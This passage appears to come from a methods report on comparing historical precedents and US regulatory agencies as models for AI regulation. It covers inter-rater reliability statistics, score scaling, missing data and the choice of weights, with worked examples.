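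These raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance according to kappa, but almost perfectly according to AC1. Krippendorff's alpha is also slightly below chance, at −0.03. Kappa and AC1 differ only because they estimate chance agreement differently, at 0.905 for kappa and 0.095 for AC1.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item. This happens regularly and is called the base-rate problem, or the kappa paradox. On one attribute in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero if one rater gives every item the same score and the other does not, however rarely they differ. If both raters give every item the same score, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI safety papers, had this problem with a set of papers that all had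 the same label.

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa miscalculates chance agreement. On this view, raters agree by chance only when at least one of them does not know the answer and guesses, which happens on only some items. Guessing would produce about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so a column with 95% "yes" answers suggests that the raters rarely guessed. Gwet estimates the share of items with a guess as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of "yes" answers, which gives 0.19 here. Guesses match half the time, so chance agreement is 0.095.

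An experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument some support. More than 300 people judged which bar on a screen was longest. Because the researchers had set the lengths, they could estimate how often two people agreed only by luck. They arranged the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. True reliability, meaning agreement minus lucky agreement, averaged 0.56. AC1 averaged 0.60, while kappa and alpha both averaged 0.24. In sessions where 99% of the items had the same correct answer, kappa fell to 0.04, although true reliability was still 0.56.

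But AC1 was much too high on the hardest task, averaging 0.39 when true reliability was 0.14. Kappa was closer, at 0.02. This matters for precedents because judging whether governments could have controlled the early internet is harder than judging which of two bars is longer.

Vach and Gerke make a more basic objection. The quantity 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same "yes" rate would *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. AC1 can therefore be high even when agreement is as low as the raters' "yes" rates allow. In the example of 20 items, each rater said "no" once, so agreement had to be 100% if both "no" answers fell on the same item, or 90% if they did not. It was 90%, and AC1 was still 0.89.

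Gwet also claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured bias against a "true" value defined by the same theory of guessing that produced AC1. This criticism applies only partly to the bar experiment, because the right answers were known, although its definition of reliability was also agreement without luck.

The dispute arises because kappa and alpha measure whether raters can tell the "yes" items from the "no" items, while AC1 measures how often they agree without guessing. For a column in a table of precedents, telling the items apart usually matters more, since a dimension helps the comparison only if it separates the rows. But when 19 or 20 out of 20 answers are "yes", there is almost no evidence of whether raters can do this, whichever formula is used. It is better to add items that should get a "no" and see whether the raters spot them.

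Switching coefficients after seeing a bad result also lets the analyst pick one that gives a better result. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data. An analyst can avoid suspicion by choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting the others alongside it, with counts of how often both raters said "yes", both said "no", and they disagreed. *Whose Safety?* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together for each label.

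### What the agency study tested

Anderson-Samways and colleagues ran into the base-rate problem when they asked specialists in regulation to check their search terms. The specialists marked each main term "Y" if it captured the quality in question and "N" if it did not. They accepted nearly every term for risk assessment, and alpha was low despite the high agreement. The researchers followed published advice and added a third rater, but alpha barely changed. They then also reported AC1 for all three lists. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals.

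| List of terms | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.879 (0.762 to 0.995) | −0.048 (−0.115 to 0.018) | 0.863 (0.716 to 1) |
| Uncertainty | 0.667 (0.507 to 0.826) | 0.288 (−0.047 to 0.623) | 0.381 (0.054 to 0.708) |
| Tail risk | 0.462 (0.260 to 0.663) | −0.116 (−0.508 to 0.277) | −0.023 (−0.463 to 0.418) |

The figures for risk assessment are exactly what three raters would produce if they judged 22 terms and four of those terms drew one objection each. This is a back-calculation, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues do not report. If it is right, the case closely resembles the example of 20 items, because no two raters rejected the same term. The specialists clearly found the list acceptable, which is what the researchers most needed to know. But the ratings hardly test whether the specialists would have noticed a bad term, especially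 since the instructions recommended snap judgments. Adding a few decoys, such as "interest rate risk", would have tested that.

The same problem appeared in reverse when the lead author and one specialist checked about 2,000 of the most frequent terms in the regulations for any that the lists had missed. They rejected almost all of these terms, so alpha was very low and AC1 very high for all three qualities. The researchers sensibly ignored both figures and kept the four terms that both raters had accepted.

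The two coefficients for uncertainty are close, and neither is high. Anderson-Samways and colleagues call the reliability "fair", using the scale Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the labels to AC1, because it tends to be higher than kappa for the same ratings. Krippendorff's standard for alpha is stricter, and Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* gives it as 0.800 normally, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions.

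The researchers kept the uncertainty list because it probably did better than chance, which they thought sufficient for choosing case studies. Hayes and Krippendorff reject that test in general, arguing that the remaining errors must be small enough for the data's intended use. The errors may be small enough for a long list of agencies to study further, but an alpha of 0.288 with an interval that includes zero is too low for choosing between two leading precedents.

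The raters did worst on tail risk, where they disagreed on more than half of the terms. The wide intervals leave room for some real agreement, but the counts suggest that the researchers were right to drop the measure. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation had 136 uses of the terms, the next highest agency had eight, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had none. The Corporation's rules include a "Catastrophic Risk Protection Endorsement", which is a kind of crop insurance.

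All of these coefficients describe how specialists judged search terms, and nobody in this exercise rated an agency. An AC1 of 0.863 is evidence that specialists accept "risk-analysis" as a term for risk assessment, but not that the Federal Reserve deserves its score. Two teams that drew up their lists of search terms separately might also rank the agencies differently. To test the reliability of the agency scores, researchers would need to compare those rankings or ask several experts to score the same agencies.

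### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Reliable scores can still be wrong. The five interviews offer a rough check on validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. The table shows the agencies that the interviewees named for each measure, with each agency's percentile in the data.

| Measure | Agencies that interviewees named, with their percentiles |
|---|---|
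| Intensity | EPA 100, FDA 98, Federal Aviation Administration 98, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 89, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency 81 |
| Expertise | EPA 96, FDA (no separate figure) |
| Enforcement | EPA 98, FDA 90, Occupational Safety and Health Administration 42, Department of Transportation 36, Department of Agriculture 4 |
| Risk assessment | Federal Reserve 100, EPA 99, Nuclear Regulatory Commission 98, SEC 97, Department of Energy 95, FDA 94, Occupational Safety and Health Administration 91, Department of Homeland Security 91, Department of Transportation 77 |
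| Uncertainty | EPA 100, Department of Energy 99, Federal Aviation Administration 98, FDA 0, Department of Homeland Security 0 |

Agreement is good on risk assessment but not on enforcement, although the interviewees sometimes disagreed with each other too. One tentatively praised the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, while another called it bad at enforcement.

The FDA's zero for uncertainty is the clearest warning, since as many interviewees named the FDA as named the EPA. The mismatch may partly be because the interviews and the count measured different things. The interviewees answered a question about regulators that seek high assurance against very uncertain risks, while the computer searched for technical phrases such as "Monte Carlo", "fault tree" and "sensitivity analysis". An agency that demands clinical trials before a drug goes on sale is dealing with uncertainty,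 even if its rules use none of those phrases.

The counts are also small. The EPA leads with 94 uses, but seven were enough to put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in the top 5%. A single rule that mentions sensitivity analysis a few times can therefore move an agency from the bottom of the column to near the top. Agreement among specialists on every term in the list would not reduce this problem.

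The interviews also cannot show whether the agencies ranked at the bottom belong there, because Anderson-Samways and colleagues asked only for agencies that did well.

### What to do when agreement is low

When raters disagree, their written reasons usually show why. If one rater scores every precedent higher than the others do, they probably read the scale differently. If the panel agrees on every precedent except the internet, that row may cover too many decades. If the panel splits into two groups with different explanations, the groups may be scoring different things.

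When raters have misread the scale, the first thing to try is rewriting it. Clearer instructions more than doubled agreement among the human coders on one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks. The raters should then score new items, or new raters should score the old ones, because people who have just argued about an item will agree on it next time even if the new wording is no better.

Splitting a dimension helps when one label covers two qualities. Anderson-Samways and colleagues began with a single measure called "uncertain risks", then realised that it combined risks of unknown probability with risks of low probability. They separated the two before any specialist rated the terms. The scale for controllable physical assets could be split in the same way, into how scarce the necessary materials are and how easily inspectors can track them. The split will double the importance of physical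 control unless the two new columns share the weight of the old one.

Raters who understand the scale sometimes still disagree. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts are ambiguous, so researchers shouldn't assume that every text has one correct classification. Historical cases can be ambiguous too. Experts who know the same facts may differ on whether export controls on encryption failed because software is uncontrollable or because governments gave up. Another round of instructions would only teach them to hide their disagreement, so the analyst should keep the full spread of scores and carry it through to the verdict.

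Dropping the dimension should be the last resort, because it sets that dimension's weight to zero and raises the weight of the others. The overall score in the agency study is a plain average, so for an agency with complete data, dropping tail risk raised the weight of each remaining measure from one sixth to one fifth. Someone who believes that catastrophic harm is the main reason to regulate AI would not give tail risk zero weight. For that person, asking a panel to score tail risk directly would be better than leaving it out, even if the panel's scores differed widely.

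## Putting scores on one scale and adding them

The EPA's rules contain 4,823,377 binding words, by the count Anderson-Samways and colleagues used, and 12.80% of its staff hold doctorates. Adding those two numbers would make no sense, because one more binding word, such as "shall", would count as much as one more percentage point of staff with doctorates. Analysts therefore convert every column to a common scale before adding, and make every scale run in the same direction. For example, if a table includes the years a treaty took to negotiate, and speed is a virtue, the shortest time should get the highest score.

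There are several ways to do the conversion, and the choice can change which precedent comes out ahead.

### Min-max scores and percentiles

Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in a column to 0 and the highest to 1:

scaled score = (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The Federal Reserve's rules contain 400,042 binding words. If the lowest value in the column is zero, its scaled score is 400,042 / 4,823,377 = 0.08. After min-max scaling, a gap that was twice as large as another is still twice as large. But scaling removes the original units, so an agency that scores 1 for enforcement has the top value in the column but could still be a weak enforcer in absolute terms.

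The scale also depends entirely on the highest and lowest cases. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building indices of country performance, warns that one extreme value can distort all the other scores, and that min-max scaling stretches small differences across the whole range when the raw values lie close together. The agency data have the first problem, since the EPA scores 1 on the study's final scale and the average agency scores 0.03.

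Percentile scaling replaces each value with the percentage of other cases that it exceeds:

percentile = 100 × (number of cases with a lower value) / (number of other cases)

The Federal Reserve's 400,042 binding words put it at the 93rd percentile. Percentiles keep the order of the cases, and an extreme value cannot distort them, but they discard how far apart the cases are. For example, the EPA's rules use the terms for uncertainty 94 times and the Federal Reserve's use them 11 times, yet their percentiles are 100 and 97.

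The number of points between one rank and the next also depends on how many cases the column contains. The top four agencies for enforcement are at percentiles 100, 98, 96 and 94, so dropping one place lowers the score by about two points. For intensity, 19 agencies are in the top 5%, so dropping one place lowers the score by only about a quarter of a point. An agency that ranks eighth on both lists therefore loses far more points for enforcement than for intensity. In a table of four precedents, dropping one place would lower the score by 33 points.

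### Closeness to AI

To measure resemblance, the analyst scores each precedent by how close it comes to AI's own value on the dimension, *a*:

closeness = 1 − |*x* − *a*| / (highest − lowest)

A precedent with the same value as AI scores 1, and the score falls as the gap between their values widens. The range from lowest to highest value has to include AI's value, or the score can turn negative.

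Suppose a panel uses the invented scale from 0 to 4 for controllable physical assets and gives the training of leading AI models a 3, nuclear weapons a 4, the internet a 2 and encryption a 0. Nuclear weapons and the internet are both one step from AI, so both get a closeness score of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and encryption gets 0.25. These scores show how far each precedent is from AI, but not in which direction. Someone drafting a treaty would want to know that AI's inputs are harder to control than uranium and easier to control than the internet, which is a good reason to print the original scores beside the closeness scores.

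For yes-or-no dimensions, closeness is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With equal weights, the total is the share of dimensions that match. Vermeer's third scenario, in which AI is dangerous and anyone can build it, matches encryption on all four features in the RAND table. It matches nuclear technology and genetic engineering on two. It matches the internet on one, or on two if "Decreasing over time" counts as a "No" for barriers to entry.

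Averaging closeness over several dimensions is the same as taking 1 minus the average gap, which the OECD lists as city-block distance. Other measures on its list count large gaps more heavily. Suppose one precedent matches AI exactly on one dimension and differs by 0.5 on another, while a second precedent differs by 0.3 on both. The first precedent is closer by average gap (0.25 against 0.30), but the second is closer if the analyst squares the gaps before averaging them (0.09 against 0.125) or uses only the largest gap (0.3 against 0.5). City-block distance suits an analyst who thinks one large difference from AI matters no more than several small ones with the same total.

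### The totals for three agencies

Whichever scale the analyst chooses, the last step is to multiply each scaled score by its weight and add the results. If the question is how closely a precedent resembles AI, the analyst uses its closeness to AI on each dimension instead of the scaled score. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts this method only where the value of a score on one dimension does not depend on the scores on the others.

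Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied min-max scaling to their five remaining dimensions and took the mean, which gives each dimension a weight of 0.2. They built the enforcement score in the same way from three figures: the total value of an agency's fines on large companies, the number of those fines above $30 million, and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value. They chose min-max scaling for enforcement to preserve the relative differences between agencies.

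The study gives the raw values for the leading agencies but not their scaled scores. The table below shows recalculated scaled scores for the top three, assuming that the lowest value in every column is zero.

| Dimension | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Expertise | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Enforcement | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Risk assessment | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
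| Uncertainty | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.695 | 0.373 | 0.348 |

The recalculation puts the Federal Reserve's mean at 0.54 times the EPA's, the same figure Anderson-Samways and colleagues report, and ranks all 21 agencies in their main table in the published order.

None of the three scores 1.00 for expertise because the top of that scale is the National Science Foundation's 37.44%, so the EPA's 12.80% becomes 0.34.

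A weighted sum shows how much each dimension contributed, but the designer of an AI regulator would learn very little about an agency from the total alone. The Federal Reserve and the SEC both total about 0.36, with nearly opposite profiles. Risk assessment contributes more than half of the Federal Reserve's total and enforcement more than half of the SEC's, and each agency scores poorly on the other's main dimension.

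### What happens on other scales

The study's summary table reports percentiles because they are easy to understand. Anderson-Samways and colleagues point out that the EPA and the Federal Reserve both have an overall score of 100 in the table, after rounding, although the EPA's mean is nearly twice as high. The percentiles affect only the presentation, because the researchers calculated the totals from min-max scores and converted them to percentiles afterwards.

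If an analyst instead converted each column to percentiles and then took the mean, the EPA would get 98.6, the Federal Reserve 95.0 and the SEC 93.2, so the EPA's lead over second place would shrink from 86% to 4%. Some agencies would also change places. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is slightly behind the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on min-max scores (0.167 against 0.170) but ahead on percentiles (85.8 against 83.2).

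There are compromises between the two methods. The European Commission's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of the index, which ranks 139 economies, treat badly skewed columns before min-max scaling. They usually pull up to five extreme values back towards the rest, and if there are more than five, they take logarithms of the whole column. They did the first for 23 of their 78 indicators and the second for 11. With logarithms, a doubling counts the same anywhere on the scale. That may suit word counts, since the difference between 5 and 10 mentions of sensitivity analysis is probably more informative about an agency than the difference between 85 and 90.

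The table shows how such treatments would affect the three agencies. The study did not try any of the variations below the first row.

| Method | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.695 | 0.373 | 0.348 |
| Mean of percentiles | 98.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| Min-max, with the EPA's uncertainty count cut from 94 to the next highest, 33 | 0.695 | 0.416 | 0.477 |
| Min-max, with logarithms of the counts for risk assessment and uncertainty (after adding 1, because some are zero) | 0.795 | 0.459 | 0.548 |

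The EPA ranks first under all four methods, but second place depends on which method is used. The SEC overtakes the Federal Reserve in the last two rows, although nothing about either agency has changed. Such results also occur outside comparisons of regulators. Mukhametzyanov's *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization* reports numerical experiments in which some problems were so sensitive to the choice of scaling that ranking methods could not settle them.

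The shape of the scale should reflect how much each improvement is worth. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of office space, where extra room is valuable until there is enough and adds less after that. Fines on large companies could work the same way. If companies start taking an agency seriously after its first ten large fines, the next hundred may add little, and a straight scale would then give the SEC too big a lead. The analyst should make this judgement before seeing the totals.

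### Removing the leader changes second place

Suppose an analyst decides that environmental law has too little in common with AI and removes the EPA from the list. The Federal Reserve was second and the SEC third, so the Federal Reserve should now rank first, but it does not if the analyst rescales the columns after the removal.

The EPA had the highest values for both intensity and uncertainty. Without it, the Internal Revenue Service sets the top of the intensity scale, with 2,930,722 binding words, and the SEC sets the top of the uncertainty scale, with 33 uses of the terms. The other three columns stay the same. The study does not include this calculation either.

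| Dimension | Federal Reserve, EPA in the table | SEC, EPA in the table | Federal Reserve, EPA removed | SEC, EPA removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Expertise | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Enforcement | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Risk assessment | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.373 | 0.348 | 0.427 | 0.493 |

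This is rank reversal, in which adding or removing one precedent makes two others swap places. Nearly all of the change comes from the uncertainty column. The SEC's rules use the terms 22 more times than the Federal Reserve's. On the scaled column, that difference is 22/94 = 0.23 with the EPA in the table and 22/33 = 0.67 without it. The weight on uncertainty is 0.2 in both cases, but each use of a term counts almost three times as much without the EPA.

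*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows that the same mechanism can produce a plainly bad choice. A hypothetical buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Scaling turns the $200 difference between the cheapest and most expensive cars into the full range from 0 to 10. The cheapest car wins easily, even though it is no better than either rival on fuel economy, performance or style.

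One remedy is to change the weights whenever the ranges change. For linear scales, Monat multiplies the old weight by the new range and divides by the old range. This reduces the weight on uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.07 (0.2 × 33/94) and the weight on intensity from 0.2 to 0.12. After the analyst rescales the five weights to sum to 1 again, the Federal Reserve leads by 0.471 to 0.439. The Department for Communities and Local Government says that scaling to the options in the table or to a wider range should make no difference to the ranking. That is true only if the weights change with the ranges, which they don't when an analyst gives every dimension a weight of 0.2 regardless of its range.

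The other remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the cases. The manual calls this global scaling, as opposed to local scaling, which uses the best and worst options in the table. Suppose the scales run from zero to 5 million binding words, 40% of staff with doctorates, 100 points for enforcement, 1,200 terms for risk assessment and 100 for uncertainty. The Federal Reserve then gets 0.354 and the SEC 0.311. Removing the EPA or any other agency can't change their order, because neither total depends on the other agencies in the table. Fixed scales also make it easier to add a precedent later, although one that falls beyond an endpoint needs a rule, such as giving it the maximum score.

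Fixed endpoints can still be wrong. If the analyst decided that 40 uses of the uncertainty terms were enough for full marks, the SEC would lead the Federal Reserve by 0.410 to 0.387. With the other four scales as above, the lead passes from the SEC to the Federal Reserve when the top of the uncertainty scale rises above about 50. Nothing in the Code of Federal Regulations establishes where the top should be. Monat recommends that decision-makers choose endpoints from their own experience of what deserves a 0 and what deserves full marks. Few people have the experience to judge how often a good regulator should mention Monte Carlo methods, which is a weakness of the measure as much as of the scale.

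Scales with written descriptions largely avoid the problem. The descriptions for 0 and 4 fix the endpoints, so the analyst can just divide every score by 4. Min-max scaling would replace those endpoints with the lowest and highest scores in the column. If four precedents scored 2, 3, 3 and 3, the 2 would become a 0 and the 3s would become 1s, and one step on the panel's scale would look like the difference between no control and complete control.

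### Missing scores

Many agencies lack a value for at least one of the five dimensions. Anderson-Samways and colleagues averaged only the values each agency had. Of the 21 agencies in their top 5%, ten had values for all five dimensions, nine for four and two for only three.

Averaging only the available scores gives the same result as filling each gap with their mean, so it still assumes a value for the missing score. Lagüera González and colleagues therefore call it "shadow" imputation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has no figure for expertise and a mean of 0.278 on the other four dimensions, so averaging treats it as if about 10% of its staff had doctorates. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, the share is 4.49%.

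There are no data on the expertise or enforcement of the office that licenses commercial space launches. Its other scores are high enough that the rule gives it a slightly higher score than the Federal Reserve for its record of fining large companies.

The analyst can also handle a single gap by dropping the agency, entering a zero, or filling in a value from a similar case. Dropping every incomplete agency would remove 11 of the top 21, including the FDA. According to the OECD handbook, deletion gives unbiased results only if the deleted cases are a random sample of the whole. That is unlikely here. The FDA has no figure for expertise because the personnel data cover its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, as a whole.

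The table recalculates the totals for three agencies under the remaining treatments. The ranks assume that only that agency's treatment changes.

| Agency | Mean of available scores | Zero for missing scores | Value from a similar agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 0.278 (4th) | 0.222 (6th) | 0.246 (5th), with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's expertise |
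| Office of Commercial Space Transportation | 0.173 (9th) | 0.104 (below the top 21) | 0.143 (12th), with its parent's enforcement and expertise still missing |
| FDA | 0.124 (15th) | 0.100 (below the top 21) | 0.211 (7th), with its parent's expertise |

Filling a gap with zero is hard to defend unless the blank means there was nothing to count, because it treats missing data as proof that an agency has no experts. A value from a similar agency is usually more plausible, but it can change a case's rank a lot. The FDA climbs eight places if it is given its parent department's share of doctorates, and that department includes many other bodies. Someone who wanted the FDA as the model for an AI regulator could greatly improve its rank with this one substitution and describe it as a technical repair.

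Statistical methods can choose a substitute for a missing score less arbitrarily. One method that Lagüera González and colleagues tested averages the ten cases most similar on the available data. Filling the gaps made little difference to most countries in the innovation ranking, but that ranking has 78 indicators, so one gap is a small part of the total. In the agency study, one gap is a fifth of the total. A table of four historical precedents also has too few cases for a method that averages ten.

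Filling a gap with a single value also hides the uncertainty about the missing figure. The OECD prefers multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and carries their spread through to the result. A simple version is to calculate the total twice, with a low value and a high one. If the Comptroller's share of doctorates is anywhere between zero and the Federal Reserve's 19.22%, its total is between 0.222 and 0.325 and its rank is between sixth and fourth. It stays behind the SEC across that range, so someone choosing among the top three doesn't need the missing figure.

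A minimum for data coverage can exclude the cases with the least data. The innovation ranking excludes any country that lacks more than about a third of the data in either half of the index. Before it adopted this rule in 2016, more than 40 countries had ranks with 90% intervals wider than 20 places. In 2025 seven did, an improvement that Lagüera González and colleagues attribute to the rule. A similar threshold in the agency study would remove the space-launch office and the Agricultural Marketing Service. The rules on hemp account for much of the Agricultural Marketing Service's uncertainty score.

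When a panel scores the table, filling in a missing score is often easier than modelling it. A blank usually means that nobody on the panel knew the precedent well enough to score it, and the analyst can ask someone who does.

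## Choosing the weights

Anderson-Samways and colleagues gave each of their five dimensions a weight of 0.2. Equal weights still imply trade-offs between the units in the table. Min-max scaling makes the full range of every column worth one point, so one more use of an uncertainty term adds as much to an agency's total as 51,000 more binding words, or as a 0.4 percentage point increase in the share of staff with doctorates. The study does not include these conversions, and few people would agree to them if asked.

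Weights in a weighted sum are always exchange rates of this kind. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove this by asking what would make up for a loss. Suppose a precedent loses one point on dimension *j* and gains *S* points on dimension *r*. Its total falls by *w*ⱼ and rises by *w*ᵣ × *S*, so it stays the same if:

*S* = *w*ⱼ / *w*ᵣ

If the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, it takes two points on the second dimension to make up for one point on the first.

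The right weights therefore depend on the units and range of each column. In Munda and Nardo's example of a sustainability index, 100 million euros of GDP makes up for one percentage point of protected species. If the index switches to GDP per head, the figure becomes about 100 euros and the weights have to change with it, even though protected species matter as much as before. Scaling does not solve the problem, since removing the EPA from the table reversed the order of the Federal Reserve and the SEC.

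People can call safety more important than cost without knowing how much of either is at stake, and Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts set weights this way. The Government Analysis Function says this approach is not valid. Safety may get a very high weight because of its name, even if the safest and least safe options hardly differ. The same could happen to a "catastrophic risk" column in a table of precedents. If every candidate gave about the same attention to catastrophes, min-max scaling would stretch tiny differences across the full scale, and the high weight would let them decide the ranking.

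### Swing weighting

The Government Analysis Function recommends swing weighting, which weights each dimension by the value of moving from its worst level to its best. Suppose the designer of an AI regulator uses the five dimensions from the agency study. The designer imagines an agency with the lowest value on every dimension and picks the dimension they would most like to raise to its highest value. That improvement gets 100 points. The designer rates the other improvements against it, then divides every rating by the sum so that the weights add up to 1. The points below are invented.

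| Dimension | Improvement from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | From no fines on large companies to the SEC's record | 100 | 0.40 |
| Expertise | From no staff with doctorates to 37.44% | 80 | 0.32 |
| Risk assessment | From no uses of the terms to 1,165 | 40 | 0.16 |
| Intensity | From no binding words to 4,823,377 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Uncertainty | From no uses of the terms to 94 | 10 | 0.04 |

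With these weights, the EPA gets 0.60, the SEC 0.48 and the Federal Reserve 0.39. With equal weights, the EPA also led, but the SEC was slightly behind the Federal Reserve.

The designer can test the points by combining them. The points for expertise and intensity add up to 100, so improving both should be exactly as attractive as improving enforcement alone. If the designer clearly prefers one of these options, at least one of the three ratings is wrong. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore anyone who answers "it depends". For example, a designer might say that doctorates are worth a lot in an agency that can punish companies and very little in one that cannot. A single weight for expertise cannot represent that view, and the usual remedy is to redefine the dimensions.

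Munda and Nardo favour a stricter method that measures the exchange rates between dimensions directly. The analyst describes two precedents that differ on only two dimensions and adjusts one score until the decision-maker finds the precedents equally good. For five dimensions, four such judgements are enough to calculate all the weights. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating importance and that it requires exact scores. A panel judging the early internet cannot supply such scores.

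### Equal weights and rankings

The best argument for equal weights is that nobody can justify any others. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* weights 166 indicators equally because the United Nations regards its goals as indivisible and because unequal weights could introduce subjective bias. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and an analyst who always uses them cannot adjust them to favour a particular precedent.

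However, with equal weights, whoever draws up the columns also determines how much weight each topic gets. Of the 166 indicators, 57 concern the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the total weight. If Anderson-Samways and colleagues had put their three figures on fines in separate columns, enforcement would have had 43% of the total weight instead of 20%.

A group that cannot agree on numbers may still agree on an order, and the Government Analysis Function notes that people give much the same ranking when asked again, which is less true of ratings. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, turn a ranking into weights with a fixed formula. For four dimensions, the first weight is:

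*w*₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

Each later weight drops the first remaining term inside the brackets, which gives 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These are the averages of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For the five dimensions above, the formula gives 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, fairly close to the designer's own weights.

The formula always gives the first dimension nearly twice the weight of the second, even if the group could hardly choose between them. Tied dimensions can split their combined weight equally, so if two of four dimensions tie for first, each gets about 0.40. The group should also rank the dimensions by how much it values moving from the worst to the best level on each, since ranking them by name alone would repeat the mistake that swing weighting avoids.

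Ratings give more information than a ranking but leave more room for error. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* tested this trade-off by simulating people whose judgements contained random errors. In some conditions, weights based on ratios still led to better decisions than weights based on ranks. It is therefore worth asking for ratings first and using a ranking if people cannot give them.

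### Comparing dimensions in pairs

Unlike swing weighting or ranking, the analytic hierarchy process has a built-in test of whether someone's answers are consistent. In this popular method, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, participants compare every pair of dimensions and say how many times as important one is as the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. This produces more comparisons than are needed to set the weights, so the answers can be checked against each other.

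Suppose someone says that enforcement matters three times as much as expertise, expertise twice as much as risk assessment, and enforcement four times as much as risk assessment. The first two answers imply that the third should be six. The method uses the principal eigenvector of the table of answers as a compromise. With three dimensions, the analyst can calculate it by multiplying each dimension's answers together and taking the cube root.

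| | Enforcement | Expertise | Risk assessment | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.625 |
| Expertise | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.238 |
| Risk assessment | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.136 |

The consistency check uses the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of dimensions, *n*, if the answers fit together perfectly and is larger if they do not:

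consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

The consistency ratio is the index divided by its average for random answers, which is about 0.58 for three dimensions. By convention, a ratio up to 0.10 is acceptable. Here λ is 3.018 and the ratio is 0.02, well below that limit.

If the same person had said that risk assessment matters twice as much as enforcement, the answers would have been circular, and the ratio would have been 0.63, far above the limit. The weights would have been 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33, which look reasonable, so an analyst who skipped the check would probably not have noticed the problem.

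The check takes time. According to *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions, while swing weighting combined with a ranking takes 2(*n* − 1). For six dimensions, that is 15 questions versus 10, and for ten it is 45 versus 18. The review rates the risk of bias as moderate for pairwise comparison and moderate to high for swing weighting, partly because one bad rating can distort the ones that follow it. The bias ratings are judgements by the reviewers, who also criticise the pairwise scale as arbitrary.

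A more serious objection is that participants can be consistent while answering the wrong question. The Government Analysis Function points out that the standard version of the method does not use swings, so participants compare dimensions in the abstract. It also says that pairwise techniques can be applied to swings. An analyst with time for the extra questions should do this, because it combines the consistency check with weights that reflect the ranges.

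### Weights derived from the data

Some methods calculate weights from the scores alone, without anyone judging what matters. *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Wolny, 2025) describes three. The entropy method gives more weight to columns in which the cases differ more. CRITIC does this too, but reduces the weight of a column that correlates with others. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation in the table.

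These three methods are attractive because anyone with the same table gets the same weights, and nobody can raise a weight to help a favourite precedent. Wolny gives all three full marks for resistance to subjectivity but the lowest mark of any method for data requirements, because they need a complete table of numbers. A table of four historical precedents contains too little information for these methods.

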